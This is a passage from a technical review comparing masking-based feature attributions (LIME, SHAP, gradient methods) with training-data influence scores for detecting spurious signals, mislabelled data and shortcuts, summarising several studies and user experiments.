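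A supplier can also gain by submitting data under several names. Suppose two suppliers each own an image, and either image alone is enough to raise the classifier's output by the full 0.8. Data Shapley gives each supplier 0.4. If one of them submits a second copy under a false name, each of the three images receives 0.27, and that supplier's total rises to 0.53. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proves that no payment rule can match Shapley values exactly and also rule out every gain from false names. It proposes grouping submissions that appear to come from the same source before calculating the values, which reduces the gain but depends on recognising the copies.

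### What a manipulator has to control

| Aim | Who could do it | What they must control | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a feature from LIME or SHAP | The model's owner | How the model responds to altered inputs | Comparing its decisions on real cases |
| Promote one training example | Whoever trains the model | The final parameters | Lower accuracy, or a model that isn't at a minimum |
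| Reduce authors' share | The developer | Further training | Lower accuracy on the authors' work |
| Inflate a supplier's payment | A data supplier | The supplier's own examples | Unusual examples |
| Collect payment twice | A data supplier | More than one identity | Duplicate examples |

In these studies, deceiving a masking method requires control of the model, while influence scores can also be manipulated by people who supply only a small part of the training data. A large model may have thousands of such suppliers.

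Outsiders can also check a masking score more easily than an influence score. A regulator who suspects that a lender's model uses race can compare its decisions on real applicants without knowing how the lender trained it. Checking an influence score directly means removing the examples and retraining, which requires the training data, the training procedure and a lot of computation. Often only the developer has all three, and the developer may have a reason to cheat.

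## Do the explanations help people find faults in a model?

Suppose an engineer must decide whether a hospital can use a finished X-ray classifier, and doesn't know that the classifier relies on the hospital tag. A faithful explanation helps only if the engineer looks at the right X-ray and recognises the tag as a problem. Few researchers have tested both influence scores and feature scores on the same task of this kind. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

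### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The researchers added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. The images were hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, or photographs of ten dog breeds.

To check that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. A model counted as faulty if this moved more than 85% of the images into the signal's class, and as normal if none of the signals moved more than 10%.

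The researchers compared heat maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They defined three measures:

| Measure | Heat maps compared | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty model's map for an image with the signal, and a map that marks only the signal | The method finds the signal |
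| Unknown signal | The faulty and the normal model's maps for an image without the signal | The user gets no warning |
| False alarm | The faulty and the normal model's maps for an image with the signal | The normal model looks faulty too |

The next table shows the bone-age results, with the tag score first and the blur score second. SmoothGrad averages derivatives over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values while calculating the derivatives.

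| Method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.51 / 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but mostly missed the blur. They also highlighted the tag when a normal model, which did not use the tag, was given a tagged X-ray. The heat map still resembled a map of the tag alone, with similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it.

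Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give no reliable warning of an unknown signal. Their figures don't clearly support this, because three of the four methods had low scores on that measure, meaning that the faulty and normal models' maps looked different. But the maps of two normal models from separate training runs might differ too, and an engineer who has only the faulty model has no normal map to compare with. The conclusion is therefore reasonable in practice, even though this measure doesn't establish it.

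All four methods are gradient-based, so these figures may not apply to LIME or SHAP. But LIME and SHAP also can't highlight a tag that the image doesn't contain, because they too score only the parts of the image being explained.

### Influence scores in the same experiment

The researchers also used influence functions to rank training images. They calculated the scores on a linear model that they had trained to imitate the network, and the two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87.

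When the query image contained the signal, the top-ranked training images contained it more often for faulty models than for normal ones. An engineer who happened to query a tagged X-ray could therefore have noticed several tagged images among the results. When the query image lacked the signal, a statistical test found no difference between faulty and normal models. That test compared only how many top-ranked training images shared the query's label, so it could have missed differences that a person would see.

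The share of matching labels can be falsely reassuring. It rose in the faulty models because every training image with the signal belonged to one class, so a ranking that follows the signal looks more consistent than one that follows the anatomy. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that influence rankings can confirm a suspicion only if the user already knows which input to inspect.

### What 200 people concluded

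In the second half of the study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with SmoothGrad heat maps, influential training images or TCAV scores. TCAV scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes. The table shows the median ratings.

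| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, faulty model | Told, normal model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who did not know about the signals never clearly rejected a faulty model, whichever explanation they saw. The explanations did make them more cautious, lowering their median rating of faulty models from 4 to 3. But influence rankings lowered the median rating of normal models by the same amount, so the medians don't show that these rankings helped people tell faulty models from normal ones.

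Even the people who had been warned rejected faulty models only when they used TCAV. TCAV had an advantage in this setting because someone who suspects stripes can test for them directly. With a heat map or a row of training images, the user still has to work out what the model has learned.

### Testing LIME and SHAP

An earlier study partly fills the gap on masking methods. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 ways of scoring input features, including LIME and KernelSHAP. They trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs using images in which every bird was against a sky and every dog was in a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate when shown only the backgrounds.

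The heat maps should therefore have highlighted the background. Their similarity to a map that marked only the background was 0.59 for LIME, 0.58 for KernelSHAP and 0.70 for integrated gradients. A more lenient comparison, which accounted for how each method scored the background without an animal, gave 0.88 for LIME, 0.78 for KernelSHAP and 0.85 for integrated gradients. The masking methods could reveal a large, visible signal about as well as many gradient-based ones. The researchers knew where to look, so this doesn't show that a person would find an unexpected signal with these methods.

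The masking methods were no better than the others at revealing mislabelled data. The researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, and compared each image's heat map with the one from a model trained on its correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so people would probably not find the wrong labels by looking at the maps. This is understandable, because the label isn't part of the picture, and a model's output can depend on the dog in a photograph even if the photograph is labelled "bird".

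A small test in the same paper suggests that influence functions suit this fault better. Adebayo and colleagues ranked training images by each image's influence on its own loss. This influence tends to be high for images whose labels conflict with the rest of the data. For 50 examples, they had to check an average of 11% of the training set. A random order would require about 50%, and a perfect ranking, with all the mislabelled images first, about 5%. This is the closest the study comes to a direct comparison of masking and influence, but the two tests measure different things, and the researchers call for much more evidence.

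They also tried influence functions on the background signal, and 91% of the top-ranked training images were "spurious". It is unclear how far this exceeds chance, because in the main experiment they had placed every training image on one of the two backgrounds.

Heat maps can look right even when the model wasn't trained on the kind of image being explained. The researchers used LIME and KernelSHAP to explain the outputs of two models on pictures of clothing. One model was trained on clothing and the other on birds and dogs. For both methods, the visual similarity of the two models' maps was 0.72, but the rank correlation between the scores was only 0.18 for LIME and 0.07 for KernelSHAP. A reader who sees the outline of a shirt might wrongly conclude that the model has learned to recognize shirts.

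In an accompanying study, 54 people judged dog-breed models using explanations from three gradient-based methods. They firmly rejected models trained on data with wrong labels, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. Their ratings of a model that relied on backgrounds were more mixed, with medians of 2 or 3. Explanations are most needed for this second kind of fault, because a model that relies on a background or a tag can give correct answers until it changes.

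### Word scores and influential texts

Some faults involve a relationship between words, which a score for each word can't express. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han and colleagues compared influence functions with gradient-based word scores on two tasks for the language model BERT: judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They did not test a masking method.

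They first checked the influence scores by retraining. Removing the 10% of training examples that most supported a prediction lowered the model's confidence by an average of 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for inference. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% for sentiment and raised it by 0.1% for inference.

The researchers then deleted one word from each query and recalculated the influence scores. The table shows how many of the training examples in the top 0.1% stayed there.

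| Deleted word | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Highest gradient score | 65% | 46% |
| Middle score | 84% | 79% |
| Most negative score | 76% | 33% |

For sentiment, deleting the highest-scoring word changed the ranking most, as expected if both explanations reflect the same evidence. For inference, deleting the word with the most negative score changed it most. Han and colleagues conclude that the two explanations agree on sentiment and disagree on inference. The disagreement may be smaller than they suggest, since a word with a strongly negative score also affects the output. On both tasks, deleting such a word changed the ranking more than deleting one with a middling score.

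Influence functions were useful for examining a known shortcut in inference models, which often decide that one sentence follows from another because the two share words. One model correctly judged that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". One of the training examples that most supported this judgment paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". These phrases share words in a different order, as the sentences about the manager do, although the topic is unrelated.

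The researchers already suspected this shortcut and measured how strongly word overlap was associated with influence. The association was almost the same whether the model predicted that the second sentence followed or that it didn't. Overlap among the influential examples therefore doesn't show that overlap caused a particular answer, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern isn't sufficient proof.

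### Heat maps against similar images

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether explanations help people judge individual predictions. They recruited 320 members of the public, who saw a photograph with an image classifier's label and confidence and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

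A third of the labels were right. The rest were wrong, half of them because the researchers had slightly altered the photographs to fool the classifier. The table shows how often people judged correctly.

| Additional help | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM (gradient-based) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation (a learned mask) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map of the most noticeable object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
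| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar images helped most on ImageNet, where their lead over Grad-CAM and the object map was statistically significant. On dog breeds, both the learned masks and the similar images made people significantly less accurate than they were with no explanation. This was partly because the classifier often mistook the dog in an altered photograph for a breed that looked almost the same, so training images of that breed made the wrong label seem right.

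The object map, a control that contained no information about the classifier, was about as helpful as Grad-CAM. People may have used both maps mainly to find the object in the picture. In a smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers, those who saw similar images were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those who saw Grad-CAM.

This is limited evidence for influence-based explanations, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the training images by their similarity inside the network, not by their effect on it. For text, *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) found that such similarity methods can reveal spurious patterns in the training data, so they may help people find faults without measuring influence. The task also differed from the engineer's, since someone can recognise that a single label is wrong without discovering why the model makes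 that kind of mistake.

### Marking what matters in the training example

An influence ranking leaves the user to guess what the top examples have in common, while a heat map doesn't show where the model learned to use a feature. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, joined the two. One version of their method works as follows:

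1. Calculate the influence I(z, q) of each training example z on the query q.
2. Select the examples with the highest and lowest scores.
3. Score each word in those examples by the derivative of I(z, q) with respect to that word.
4. Highlight the top-scored words, or count which ones appear most often across the selected examples.

The researchers tested this on film reviews that contained a rating such as "8/10". Reversing the rating, for instance from 1 to 9, flipped 34% of a sentiment model's predictions, so the model relied on the rating. They then recorded how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the five words that each method ranked highest.

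| Method | Reviews in which a rating appeared in the top five |
|---|---|
| Random words | 1.7% |
| Influence alone | 0% |
| Integrated gradients alone | 78% |
| Influence with plain gradients | 98% |
| Influence with integrated gradients | 78% |
| Similarity with integrated gradients | 53% |

The best combinations did very well, but results depended on which methods the researchers combined. The score for influence alone is a little unfair, because that version counted every word in the influential reviews equally.

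Nine graduate students then looked for planted patterns, such as an adjective that the researchers had inserted only into positive training reviews. Each student saw explanations for misclassified reviews and could query the model with new inputs. They identified the pattern 3.7% of the time with influence alone, 31.6% with integrated gradients and 47.0% with the two combined. They mostly gave up early with influence alone, averaging 6.4 queries, compared with 28.6 for the combination.

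With so few students, the difference between integrated gradients and the combination could easily be due to chance. The students also knew there was a pattern to find, and the reviews they saw contained it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for suitable test examples the biggest limitation of their approach.

One study used masking to check what its explanations suggested. In a hate-speech classifier, its combined method highlighted words and symbols that should not matter much by themselves, such as "white", "you" and "!". Replacing "white" with a mask token flipped 33.3% of predictions on tweets that contained it, and replacing "!" flipped 7.6%, while masking a random word flipped 1.8%. Training examples can suggest a fault to test with masking, although a mask may also affect the output simply because it is unfamiliar to the model.

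### When the signal is missing from the query

The combination can also help find an unknown signal when the model relies on its absence. Suppose the X-ray classifier labels a pneumonia patient healthy because the X-ray has no tag. A heat map of that X-ray can't mark the missing tag, but the influential training images may include tagged ones, and the combined method can mark the tag in those.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, developed a version for images. They measure influence by gradient similarity, with both gradients scaled to length one, and take the derivative of this score with respect to each pixel of the training image:

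map of z = derivative of cos(∇L(q, θ), ∇L(z, θ)) with respect to the pixels of z

The same training image can have different maps for different queries. For a photograph of a person with a dog, the map marked the person when the query was a person and the dog when the query was a dog.

They illustrate the aim with a linear model. Suppose a model learns a severity score from cloudiness and the strength of a tag, with a penalty of 1 on large weights. Only one training image has a tag. Its tag strength is 2, its cloudiness is 0 and its severity is 2. For a clear lung with a tag strength of 1, the model predicts

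(1 × 2 × 2) / (2² + 1) = 0.8

An influence score attributes the whole 0.8 to that one training image, and the combined score attributes it to the tag in that image.

The calculation is only approximate in a deep network. Bacha and George checked their maps by masking regions of training images and retraining. They also report that the maps revealed small-patch shortcuts, which conventional methods had missed. This is a promising answer to the unknown-signal problem, but it doesn't show that a person would notice the patch or recognise it as a fault. The method uses gradients throughout, so the results aren't evidence about masking the query.

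### Searching without a suspicion

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes methods for finding suspicious patterns automatically, by grouping the heat maps for a whole dataset and looking for unusual clusters. Researchers had earlier used one such method to discover that a classifier recognised horses partly by photographers' watermarks. Clustering reduces the need to guess which image to inspect, but a person still has to decide whether a cluster reflects a fault.

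In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use a language model to propose patterns in text, such as the presence of the word "never", and to write each pattern as a small program that returns true or false. They keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure how the classifier's prediction changes.

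For models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, this method confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT and six for a similar model, RoBERTa. It found none that a sentiment classifier relied on, which shows that the last step is necessary, because a pattern can predict the label in the data without the model using it. Rewriting should also produce more natural inputs than inserting a mask token does. The method can find only patterns that a language model generates and can express as a rule, and the study doesn't compare it with influence scores or masking.

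Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly studied masking methods and influence methods separately. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people one of each and compared how well each helped them find the same shortcut, mislabelled data or language-model fault. The tests on hand-built networks with known answers covered only feature scores, and the language-model experiment that filtered sentences out of the corpus covered only ways of ranking training text.

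The available figures for language models come from very different tasks, so they don't show whether masking or training-data influence is better at finding faults. ContextCite was far better at finding hidden instructions in a model's input than the influence methods tested by Li and colleagues were at finding harmful examples in a model's training data.
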